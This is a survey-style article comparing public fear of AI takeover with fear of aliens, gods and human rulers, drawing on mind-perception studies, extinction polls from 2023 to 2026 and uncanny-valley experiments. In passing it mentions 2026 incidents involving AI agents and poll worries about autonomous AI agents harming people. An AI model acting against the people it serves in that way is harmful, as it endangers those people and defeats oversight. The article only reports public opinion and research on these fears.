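# Fear of AI takeover compared with fear of other powerful agents

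## What is compared, and how people perceive other minds

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain decisive control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people survive it. People have imagined three others in that role, drawn from fiction, religion and political history: an alien species, a god, and other human beings, usually a ruler or an organisation. A "powerful agent" here means anything that people believe has aims and enough power to override ours, which includes all four.

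Critics of the fear of AI takeover disagree about what is wrong with it. Some say it treats machines as too much like us, because it assumes they have a human appetite for power. Others say nearly the opposite, that it treats machines as too different, in the way people have often treated foreigners. Evidence on whether people fear AI more than the other three agents, and why, bears on this dispute. No published study appears to compare all four agents in a single design, so most comparisons have to draw on separate surveys and experiments in which different people answered different questions. The results of these comparisons depend a good deal on what those questions measured.

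### Four things called fear

The word "fear" can mean a felt emotion, a stated concern, a judgment of likelihood or a judgment of badness. Philosophers have long drawn part of this distinction. Davis's *A Causal Theory of Experiential Fear* (published online 2020) separates being afraid, a state such as fright or dread, from being afraid that something is the case, an attitude to a proposition. A person can be afraid that it will rain without feeling fright.

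Survey answers about AI are mostly closer to the second kind. Stated concern is the worry a person reports, for example by ticking "very concerned" on a questionnaire, whether or not they feel anything at the time. Perceived likelihood is how probable they think the event is, and judged badness is how terrible they think it would be.

People who think an AI takeover is equally likely may still differ in how much they worry about it, because they disagree about how bad it would be or because one has it more in mind. Suppose Marta and Idris both put the chance of a takeover in their lifetimes at one in twenty. Marta expects it to kill nearly everyone and calls herself very concerned. Idris expects the machines to run things competently and leave people alone, and calls himself slightly concerned. A survey that asked only about likelihood would record no difference between them. Even if Idris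 came to agree with Marta about how bad a takeover would be, their concern could still differ, because she has read about little else this month and he has not thought about it since the spring. *Why Do We Worry When Scientists Say There Is No Risk?* supports this last point, using the rise and fall of public attention to an issue as evidence that perceived risk can change with salience even when probability and severity stay the same.

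Studies disagree about how closely these measures are related in practice. Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, found only a weak correlation between worry and perceived risk, even when both questions concerned the same hazard. In *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, by contrast, 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 non-experts answered separate questions about badness, worry and probability, and their worry largely followed their probability judgments. The wording may explain part of the conflict, since a question about the level of risk can lead people to blend probability with severity, unlike a question about probability alone. Sjöberg also proposed a distinction between abstract hazards and concrete ones that people can sense. A takeover seems to be an abstract hazard, since nobody has witnessed one. In any case, a figure for concern about AI should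 not be put on the same scale as a figure for the likelihood of, say, an alien invasion.

### Why people see minds in things

If people fear any of the four agents, they fear it as something with a mind of some sort. Only the human agents have the kind of mind that people meet every day. To understand the others, people rely at least partly on anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits, feelings or motives to something that is not human. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) presents the best-known theory of when people do this and proposes three causes.

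One reason people see humanlike minds in other things is that they know more about humans than about any other kind of agent. Human psychology therefore comes readily to mind when they try to understand something unfamiliar, especially if it resembles a person. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (Waytz, Gray and colleagues, 2010) reviews evidence that people attribute more mind to things that look human or just move at a human speed.

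The second cause is the need to understand and predict, which psychologists call effectance motivation. A car seems to have a mind of its own when it lurches forward under braking, but not when it responds normally. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) tested this cause in five studies. Making a nonhuman agent appear less predictable, or raising people's incentives to master it, increased anthropomorphism. The review describes a simpler case, in which people who had no control over a set of moving marbles attributed more intention to them.

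The third cause is the need for company. Lonely people ascribe more mental states to pets and machines, and they also believe more strongly in God. *Social Cognition Unbound* (Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo, 2010) applies the same three causes to "wrathful gods, fickle computers, and selfish genes", so the theory is not specific to technology.

When people think about the mind of an agent that might overpower them, the need to predict it probably matters most. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2014) observes that people seek closeness with friends but monitor and anticipate their enemies, and that both activities lead them to think about the other's mind. It also reports that people see more intention behind bad outcomes than good ones, and that intended harm feels worse. An electric shock, for example, hurts more when someone delivers it on purpose. Together, these findings suggest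 a loop in which people attribute a mind to something threatening, which then makes the threat feel worse. This loop is an inference from studies of marbles, shocks and gods, and would need to be tested with AI.

The theory explains when people perceive minds, but not whether they are right to, since the same processes operate when someone correctly infers what another person wants.

### Agency and experience

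The standard reference on what sort of mind people attribute to others is *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, a short paper in *Science* by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007). They surveyed just over 2,000 people online about thirteen characters. Seven were living humans: a 7-week-old fetus, a 5-month-old infant, a 5-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a sociable robot called Kismet.

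Each respondent compared the characters two at a time on one of eighteen capacities. One person might judge which character in each pair was better able to feel joy, while another did the same for pain or planning. The researchers averaged the answers into a score for each character on each capacity and calculated how strongly the capacities were correlated across the characters. They then ran a principal component analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying scales that can reproduce most of the differences in a set of ratings.

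The analysis produced two scales. The first, Experience, accounted for 88% of the variance and included eleven capacities: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The second, Agency, accounted for another 8% and included self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind?*, a news account of the study, describes how respondents rated most of the characters. They rated normal adults, including themselves, highest in both agency and experience. They rated the infant high in experience and low in agency, and saw God as capable of moral action but with little capacity to feel. The fetus and the man in a vegetative state were rated low in agency and middling in experience, and the dead woman was seen as having neither. Respondents gave the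 robot very little experience and some agency, though much less than God or a human adult. Kurt Gray's interpretation was that experience gives an entity moral worth, while agency makes it responsible for what it does.

Respondents saw both the robot and God as more able to act than to feel. Psychologists have proposed this profile as one reason why some near-human robots seem eerie. The profile alone cannot explain fear of AI, however, unless believers dread God as they would a hostile machine. God fit it much more closely than the robot did, and most of the respondents were at least moderately religious.

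The study also did not measure fear or how threatening the characters seemed. The list included no alien or organisation, and Kismet had no power over anyone. The ratings were collected years before ordinary people could hold a long conversation with a machine, and people today might well rate a current AI system differently from Kismet, at least on agency.

### How many dimensions?

The two scales became the usual terms in research on perceived minds, but later work has challenged them. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life*, objected to the 2007 study's method. Each respondent in that study had considered only one capacity, so the design could show how people rank beings, but not which capacities people think belong together. Weisman and colleagues instead asked each person about forty capacities. Most people judged a single character, which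 in the early studies was either a beetle or a robot. A final study divided 431 people among 21 entities, ranging from an adult to a stapler.

All four of their studies produced three factors. "Body" covered hunger, pain and tiredness, "heart" covered embarrassment, guilt and telling right from wrong, and "mind" covered remembering, seeing and working toward a goal. But when they repeated the original comparison task, they found the original two factors, agency and experience. They concluded that agency and experience may describe how people compare different beings, and that body, heart and mind describe how people divide up mental life. Agency and experience are therefore more useful for comparing machines, gods, aliens and rulers.

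Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also found three dimensions, but had a different objection to the 2007 scales. Several capacities fitted both scales about equally well, and Agency combined planning with morality and memory. In his own studies, Agency split into two dimensions. One covered moral judgment, self-regulation and understanding other people, and the other, which he called Reality Interaction, covered perceiving, learning, communicating and acting. This distinction matters for AI takeover because the machine people worry about is presumably one that learns and acts very well but has no conscience. On the 2007 Agency scale, its competence would raise its score and its lack of morals would lower it, so the average would hide the combination that makes it worrying.

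In *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022) found only one dimension. In four studies, 270 students rated about forty entities, and every student rated every entity on every capacity. The entities included God, Google, Siri, the United Nations, rocks, whales and a murderer. A single scale from "no mind" to "highly developed mind" explained 80% to 85% of the variance. In a related conference abstract, *Expanding the Mind Club*, Tzelios, Williams and Bliss-Moreau report that forcing the data into two factors produced something roughly like agency and experience, but the fit was poor.

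The 2007 figures are consistent with this reading, since Experience alone accounted for 88% of the variance. But the students rated only six to nine capacities in each study, which gives further dimensions little chance to appear, as Tzelios and colleagues acknowledge. A list that runs from a rock to an adult human also contains one very large difference, between things with minds and things without. That difference can hide the smaller ones among things that clearly have minds, which are the differences that matter here. A single scale also can't show that God and an infant have opposite kinds of mind.

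How people perceive minds also varies by culture. Willard and McNamara (2019), in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, found two factors, agency and experience, in American and Canadian samples, but three among two groups in Fiji, with the additional factor concerning social relationships. Many Pacific societies also hold that nobody can truly know another's mind and that it is rude to guess, whereas most of what psychologists know about how people perceive minds comes from places where guessing is normal.

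Studies disagree about how many dimensions there are, but most that find more than one distinguish something like feeling from something like thinking. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, found "emotion" and "intelligence" dimensions using a questionnaire that avoided plainly biological capacities such as hunger. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* (2025) found a split between bodily sensation and cognition in every solution it examined, though its questions about infants and children also produced other factors. The distinction between feeling and thinking in the 2007 result therefore looks safe to use, at least for American adults.

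### Human-like minds and alien minds

A mind can score high for agency and still be alien, meaning that its motives and ways of thinking cannot be inferred from human ones. The invaders in many films have human-like minds, since they want territory, slaves or revenge. A machine built on Earth could have an alien mind if it pursued an aim that no person has ever cared about. Both could plan, remember and communicate equally well, so the 2007 scales might put them at the same point.

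A humanlike appearance is separate from humanlike motives. An android with skin and a voice might have no motive that a person would recognise, while people can easily picture a program with no body as jealous or ambitious. People tend to link the two, because a human appearance leads them to see more mind, but neither is evidence of the other. The word "anthropomorphism" blurs the distinction, since *On seeing human* defines it to include characteristics, motivations, intentions and emotions. A person who flinches at a robot's face and a person who expects an AI system to crave power are both anthropomorphising in that broad sense, but only the second has made a claim about what the machine would do.

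## What surveys show about fear of AI beside fear of other threats

Surveys that compare AI with other threats mostly ask about human extinction, which is easy to describe briefly and could also result from bombs, viruses or invaders. This leaves out other fears about AI, so someone who dreads being ruled by machines but does not expect to die as a result may answer "not very concerned".

### Nine ways for humanity to end

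The closest thing to a direct comparison is a YouGov poll from 7–11 April 2023, which surveyed 1,000 American adult citizens online about nine possible causes of human extinction. ChatGPT had been available for about four months, and more than 1,000 technology leaders had recently signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. YouGov first asked how likely AI was to end the human race. It then asked how concerned people were about that possibility, skipping the 10% who thought it impossible.

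Sixty-six percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and the same share were concerned about world war doing so. The share was 53% for a pandemic, 52% for climate change, 46% for AI, 42% for an act of God, 37% for an asteroid, 31% for a global inability to have children, and 25% for an alien invasion.

Five of the nine causes involve an agent if "act of God" is read literally. More Americans worried about what other people might do than about AI, and far fewer worried about aliens than about AI. The figures for AI and God were close, and each has a margin of error of about three points, so their order is uncertain. The human causes are hard to compare with the others, though. A nuclear war could kill everyone without anybody wanting it to, and the list did not include a dictator or a world government. The 66% may reflect fear of the weapons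 more than fear of any person with the power to override everyone else's wishes.

For six of the causes, the table sets concern beside perceived likelihood.

| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned | Think it at least somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| Act of God | 42% | 62% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
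| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

The two columns nearly match for AI, aliens and world war. For an act of God they are 20 points apart, so many people must have thought it likely without being concerned about it. Perhaps they expect God to end the world one day and trust him to do it justly. Or they may have taken the phrase in its insurance sense, as a flood or an earthquake, and thought such a disaster likely in the very long run but not worth worrying about. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023), a commentary from a career-advice organisation, sets the item aside because it was unclear whether respondents meant it literally.

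The other gaps are small, and even a large one would prove little about how afraid people are, because each figure measures the share of people who gave an answer and not how strongly they felt. If 46% were faintly uneasy about AI and 25% were terrified of aliens, AI would still rank higher. Equal shares may also be made up of different people, so the 25% who were concerned about an alien invasion need not be the same 25% who thought one likely.

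Sixty percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those over 64, whereas concern about nuclear weapons and world war did not vary with age. This difference is not specific to AI, because the age gap was about as large for climate change, asteroids, aliens, infertility and acts of God. Younger people seem to worry more about extinction from most causes, including several unrelated to technology.

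Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Non-users were also less concerned about some of the other causes, so the difference may reflect who used AI in early 2023 as much as what they learned from it.

### How the question changes the answer

In the same month, the think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults similar questions in different forms. The two polls show how much measured "fear of AI" depends on how the question is asked.

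| What American adults reported in April 2023 | Share | Pollster |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | YouGov |
| AI at least somewhat likely to end the human race, with no date given | 44% | YouGov |
| Worry at least a fair amount in daily life about AI's negative effects | 28% | Rethink Priorities |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% | Rethink Priorities |
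| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
| AI is the single most likely cause of human extinction | 4% | Rethink Priorities |

These answers are compatible, because a person can think AI might end humanity in some distant century, rank nuclear war above it, and rarely think about either. When Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war, and almost no one chose a threat that many people would have ranked second or third.

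Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried about AI in daily life, because the word "concerned" can mix anxiety with judgments of how likely and how bad something is. About 72% said they worried little or not at all. The question covered every negative effect of AI, so active worry about extinction was presumably even rarer. However, the researchers did not ask about daily worry over anything else, and people may worry just as little about nuclear war.

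In a smaller survey in June 2023, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked 402 American residents about AI in general. Most disagreed with the statement "I worry that AI will take over the world", which mentions takeover rather than extinction. People who were lonelier or more neurotic took a less favourable view of AI's large-scale impact. *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) brought the study to a wider audience in March 2026, but the answers were nearly three years old by then and do not measure opinion in 2026. The survey's result is consistent with YouGov's 46%, which was also less than half.

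Naming a threat may increase concern. In its April poll, YouGov asked about the end of the human race before naming any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Shortly afterwards, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a broader event that includes it. The label fits only loosely, since concern is not a probability. Still, a list of nine vivid catastrophes probably creates some worry that people did not have before the poll.

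Asking people to choose one threat, or to judge a ten-year period, changed their answers a great deal, but other changes to the wording mattered much less. A larger YouGov poll earlier that month, of 20,810 adults, had asked about AI and extinction straight after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics suspected that this had biased the result, but the nine-cause poll dropped that lead-in and produced the same total of 46%. YouGov also ran a small experiment on the proposed pause in AI development, assigning people at random to one of three wordings. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the signatories' fears, and 60% with the fears and a reply from critics.

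### Prompted lists and unprompted answers

All of these respondents had just read the words "artificial intelligence". For the Rethink Priorities report *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) instead asked 1,452 British adults to type in the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any answers. The survey ran from 31 July to 2 August 2024. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the sorting by hand.

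Based on a survey weighted to match the population, an estimated 9% of British adults would name AI in answer to an open question about threats. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42%, pandemics at 37%, and asteroids and other cosmic events at 25%. Three-quarters of people named war or weapons of some kind. Earlier surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory used the same open format and found similar figures for AI, about 7% in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands.

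In its British polls, YouGov asks people to choose up to three causes of extinction from a list. In 2023, about 17% chose robots or AI, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted in Elsey and Moss's survey. Only 38% chose climate change, while 58% named it unprompted. Elsey and Moss note that nearly all of their respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's seem to have chosen about two, which would lower every figure in the YouGov poll. To explain why AI's share was still higher there, they suggest that many people never think of extinction by AI but find it plausible when someone mentions it. Alternatively, people may think of it but not say so for fear of looking silly, and seeing it on an official list reassures them.

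Weak evidence supports the second explanation. In its 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities also asked people to guess what share of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years. Guesses about other people can reflect a view that respondents would rather not admit to. The median guess was 13%, while 9% of respondents held the view themselves. The gap might mean people were slightly reluctant to admit the view, though they may just have guessed badly.

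AI also moved up the list in the British series. In 2016, only 5% picked it, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023). In YouGov's 2016 poll, 2% picked an alien invasion, 2% picked a zombie outbreak, and 38% picked nuclear war.

A much more recent US survey found a similar pattern. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,128 adult citizens on 14–16 August that year and again let them choose up to three causes. Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Robots or AI came fifth with 16%, while 12% chose a religious apocalypse and 2% an alien invasion.

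Most or all of the drop in fear of aliens, from 25% in the nine-cause poll to 2% here two years later, comes from the change of format, because a person who is somewhat concerned about aliens has little reason to rank them among the top three. The order of the agents is more informative, since it is the same in both polls: human weapons, AI, God, aliens. The least certain part is again AI's place above God, because the August 2025 poll had a margin of error of nearly four points. That placing also varies by party. Among Democrats, 12% chose AI and 5% a religious apocalypse, while Republicans chose the two about equally often, at 18% and 19%.

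### Extinction beside nearer harms

Some critics object that talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's more ordinary harms, such as biased algorithms and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, published in April 2025. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

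The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried participants much more whatever they had read. Because the researchers controlled who read what, this is strong evidence against the argument that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. It is weaker evidence about how bad people think extinction would be. Participants may have worried more about biased decisions and misinformation because these already happen and so seemed more certain.

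YouGov (2025) polled adult US citizens in June 2025 and found that 63% were very concerned about AI spreading misleading video and audio, and 50% about people becoming more dependent on technology. Only 16% were very concerned about AI ending the human race.

However, some nearer harms worry people less than extinction does. In the same June survey, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, while 35% of workers were concerned about losing their job or some hours to it. People seem to expect AI to take mainly other people's jobs. In August 2025, 62% of Americans told YouGov that AI would destroy more jobs than it created, but only 22% of workers were very or fairly worried about their current job.

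People can also believe that AI might cause human extinction and still give the issue low priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the magazine's poll of 3,008 registered American voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and didn't name AI. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives, which fits Sjöberg's proposed distinction between abstract hazards and hazards that people can sense. The headline's "don't care" goes too far, though, because voters may rank issues by what they think a government can fix, or by what they need this year.

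### Concern from 2023 to September 2026

Pollsters have rarely asked the public the same question about AI year after year, as Our World in Data points out. YouGov's question about AI ending the human race is a partial exception. According to YouGov (2023), 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned in April 2023 and 43% that November. The share had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, as MarketingProfs reported, and was 37% in March 2025 before returning to 43% in June. With margins of error of three or four points, this looks like a dip and a recovery. Concern about extinction did not rise steadily over those two years, even though AI systems improved a great deal.

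YouGov surveyed another 1,770 American adults for Yahoo on 23–27 October 2025. Android Central (2025) reported the results under the headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. If the headline is right, at least a tenth of respondents must have considered both outcomes likely. The two beliefs are consistent, since a machine could destroy humanity without being more intelligent than people, for instance by running weapons badly. But these respondents may also have agreed with each statement without comparing them.

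Americans had become more pessimistic about AI in general by early 2026. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens, of whom 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17% expected a positive one. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had become less favorable after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

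Incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, followed over the summer, along with a public argument about extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. On 13–15 September, the research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults about the risk for Politico. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% believed that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

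Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gets its headline figure by counting everyone who saw at least a moderate risk. Without those who saw only a moderate risk, the figure would be 37%. Respondents rated the size of the risk and were not asked whether they feared it.

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September. It found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival, and 38% were very concerned. YouGov's figures from June 2025 were far lower, at 43% and 16%, but its question made a much stronger claim, that AI "will cause the end of the human race", so it is hard to say how much of the difference reflects a change in opinion.

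Events can change such answers quickly. In January 2022, 43% of Britons picked nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction. After Russia invaded Ukraine, YouGov found that 61% did, while the figures for all other causes stayed about the same. The incidents of 2026 may have had a similar effect on answers about AI, but none of the September polls appears to have repeated an extinction question from before the incidents. Quinnipiac did repeat one broader question from March, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The answers had barely changed, with 53% now expecting more harm.

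Quinnipiac also compared machine and human agents more directly than most pollsters. Asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The human threats in the 2023 list involved nuclear weapons, but both options here involve AI, so the main difference is who decides to do the harm. Respondents who chose human misuse may have thought it more likely rather than worse, since people have misused earlier technologies. They could also be worried about autonomous AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same month that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

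### What respondents picture when they hear "AI"

None of these polls shows what people had in mind when they answered. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, approached this by asking Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". They recruited about 1,000 people in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. After removing answers that a chatbot seemed to have written, they had 11,790 metaphors, which they grouped into 20 common types with the help of clustering software. People compared AI to a tool, a brain, a friend, a library, a thief and a god.

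To measure how human each metaphor made AI sound, the researchers used a language model that predicts missing words. They compared the probability that it would refer to AI as "he" or "she" with the probability that it would use "it":

score = log [ P("he" or "she") / P("it") ]

Comparing AI to a teacher scores above zero because "He is a teacher" is a more natural sentence than "It is a teacher". Comparisons that go better with "it" score below zero. The researchers also scored the metaphors for competence and for warmth, meaning how friendly and trustworthy they made AI seem.

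Most of the metaphors portrayed AI as warm and competent. Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%. Concern about extinction in the YouGov polls fell over roughly the same months, which would make sense if people had begun to think of AI as a friendly assistant. But the timing alone is weak evidence of a link, and the metaphor data end before concern rose again in 2025.

"God", "brain" and "thief" were the metaphors that best predicted whether people trusted AI and were willing to use it. People who compared AI to a thief tended to trust it less, but those who compared it to God did not, so at least some people who see something godlike in AI are drawn to it. They may have been thinking of an all-knowing being rather than a punishing one.

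Cheng and colleagues asked people for a metaphor for how AI works, which would lead most of them to think of products they knew. A question about extinction may make people think of something else, especially when the option reads "Robots / artificial intelligence", as it does in YouGov's lists. A pollster's description of AI could matter for the same reason. In early 2023, Monmouth University introduced it as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Two or three months later, 48% did in the Rethink Priorities poll. Rethink Priorities offered more answer options, which may explain part of the gap, but it also suspected that Monmouth's phrase had led people to imagine a hostile machine with a will of its own.

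## Fear of machines that look or think like people

Someone who pictures a robot with a rubber face when they hear "AI" may feel uneasy before thinking about what the machine could do. People fear tyrants and invaders for their actions, so if this unease explained most of the fear of AI, the two fears would have little in common. Psychologists have studied whether the unease comes from how a machine looks, the kind of mind people see in it, or a sense that it threatens something they value.

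### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as they look more human, until the robots look almost human and become unnerving. In his account, liking then falls steeply before recovering for a perfect likeness. This dip is called the "uncanny valley". A toy robot would come before the drop, while an android with lifelike skin and a fixed stare would be near the bottom.

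Researchers still dispute this shape. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, noted that the few earlier tests gave the valley only mixed support. Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024), in *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*, note that hardly any robot in current research looks human enough to show whether liking rises again past the valley. Many experiments also compare only two machines, which can show that people find the more human-like one creepier, but showing a curve that rises, falls and rises again takes at least four points. Ratajczyk's doctoral dissertation treats the valley's causes and shape as open questions.

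Several explanations refer only to appearance. Near-human robots may remind people of death, or their faces may have some abnormal feature. People may also expect a very human-looking robot to move like a person, and feel disturbed when it moves like a machine. A review in Cheetham's collection *The Uncanny Valley Hypothesis and Beyond* (2018) supports a related idea, that eeriness comes partly from perceptual mismatch, such as realistic skin around obviously artificial eyes. If any of these explanations is right, a robot could unnerve people who did not think it had a mind, let alone a plan to harm them. Monkeys also seem to show the effect, and Gray and Wegner accept this as a sign that perceiving a mind is not always the cause.

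### Machines that plan and machines that feel

Gray and Wegner proposed that a human-like face is often unnerving because it leads people to see a mind behind it, especially a capacity to feel. People are used to machines that carry out plans but expect them not to feel, so a face that seems able to show fear violates a deep expectation. Gray and Wegner tested this using the distinction between agency and experience they had helped introduce in 2007.

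In one experiment, 120 people recruited at subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, each watched a 12-second video of Kaspar, a lifelike robot. Some saw its face, while others saw it from behind with its wiring exposed. Everyone rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). The average rating was 1.77 among people who saw the face and 1.32 among those who did not.

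Psychologists often express such a gap as Cohen's d, which makes it possible to compare studies that used different scales:

d = (mean rating in one group − mean rating in the other) / standard deviation within the groups

The d is about 0.65, a medium-sized difference by convention, but an average of 1.77 is close to "not at all". The face made people slightly more uneasy, but it can't have frightened many of them.

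People who saw the face also rated Kaspar as more able to feel pain and fear (1.71 against 1.30), but no more able to plan or control itself. When the researchers used both ratings to predict unease, the rating for feeling predicted it (β = 0.42) and the rating for planning and self-control did not (β = −0.05). These figures alone don't rule out that people who already felt uneasy read feelings into the robot.

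Gray and Wegner therefore left out the face and varied only the mental abilities the machine was said to have. Forty-five people read about a supercomputer called the Delta-Cray. One version described it as a normal computer but much more powerful, another said it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions, and a third said it had self-control and could plan ahead and act independently. Average unease was 1.22 for the ordinary computer, 1.36 for the one that could plan, and 3.27 for the one that could feel. They concluded that people are happy to have robots that do things but not robots that feel things.

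This experiment is good evidence that a machine with feelings can unsettle people even if it has no face, but weaker evidence that a machine that plans does not unsettle them. The emotional description raised the computer's rating for experience by 3.5 points, while the planning description raised its rating for agency by about 2.1. With roughly 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of agency. Self-control is also a reassuring trait, and no participants read about a computer that planned to do something its owners opposed.

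If broken expectations cause the unease, a person who cannot feel should also be unnerving. Another 44 people saw a picture of a man and read that he was normal, that he could not plan or make goals, or that he could not feel pain, pleasure or fear. The average uncanniness rating was 1.88 for the normal man, 1.98 for the man who could not plan and 2.88 for the man who could not feel. Gray and Wegner connect this result to the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no conscious experience. In their view, people find it eerie when a machine can feel or a human cannot.

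### A human-like mind without a human-like face

In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, Stein and Ohler (2017) used virtual reality to test whether people's beliefs about a character's mind affect how eerie it seems. Participants watched two digital characters have an emotional exchange. The researchers presented the characters as controlled by either humans or computers, and as either scripted or autonomous. The characters seemed eeriest to participants who believed they were watching autonomous artificial intelligences. Because this difference depended on what participants believed, flaws in the characters' faces could not explain it. Stein and Ohler called the effect an "uncanny valley of mind" and linked it to a threat to human distinctiveness, since people regard empathy and social understanding as especially human.

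*The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine* (Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments in which people read descriptions of a new generation of robots. People found a robot that could feel eerier than one that could plan and control itself, which agrees with Gray and Wegner. But they also found the planning robot eerier than a robot that was merely a tool, so agency seems to cause some unease too. The differences shrank when the text placed the robot in a nursing setting, perhaps because people think feelings are useful in a nurse. Describing the robot as male or female did not affect the differences.

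Grundke, Appel and Stein described a robot called Ellix to people as either a tool that followed instructions or a machine that could think and feel. Among 391 mostly young German speakers, the average eeriness rating on a seven-point scale was 1.91 for the tool and 3.38 for the robot with a mind. Among 617 Americans with a wider range of ages, the averages were 2.40 and 3.78.

The table compares the sizes of these effects. The figures for Gray and Wegner are calculated from their published means and standard deviations, and Grundke and colleagues calculated the figure for Appel and colleagues.

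| What people saw or read about | Compared with | Difference in eeriness (d) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspar's face | Kaspar from behind | 0.65 | Gray and Wegner |
| A supercomputer that feels | An ordinary powerful computer | 4.4 | Gray and Wegner |
| A robot that feels | A robot that is only a tool | 1.08 | Appel and colleagues |
| A robot that thinks and feels (German speakers) | A robot that is only a tool | 0.98 | Grundke and colleagues |
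| A robot that thinks and feels (Americans) | A robot that is only a tool | 0.74 | Grundke and colleagues |

A d of 4.4 is extraordinarily large for psychology, and the later experiments suggest that the true effect is much smaller but still substantial. Even the robot with a mind scored below the midpoint of the scale in both larger samples. That robot had both agency and experience, so the two bottom rows cannot show which caused the unease.

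Reactions also varied between people. Among German speakers, the gap between the two robots was about twice as large for those with little interest in technology as for those with a lot. Americans showed a smaller difference in the same direction. People who disliked robots beforehand also showed a larger gap. Strongly monotheistic participants found both robots eerier in the German-speaking sample, but not in the American one. People who readily anthropomorphise cars and other objects were no more uneasy than others, which fits poorly with the idea that unease about AI is a side effect of a general habit of seeing minds in things.

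A human-like mind in a machine does not always make people uneasy. Grundke and colleagues cite research in which attributing a moderate amount of mind to a machine made people trust it more or find it more useful. People may welcome a mind in a machine that has to understand its user, even if they find the idea slightly creepy.

### Blurring the line between people and machines

Stein and Ohler's explanation draws on the concept of distinctiveness threat, which is unease at something that blurs the line between humans and other things, rather than fear for one's safety or livelihood. The concept comes from research on social groups. People define their own group partly by how it differs from others, and they can feel threatened when that difference seems to disappear, even if the other group does them no harm.

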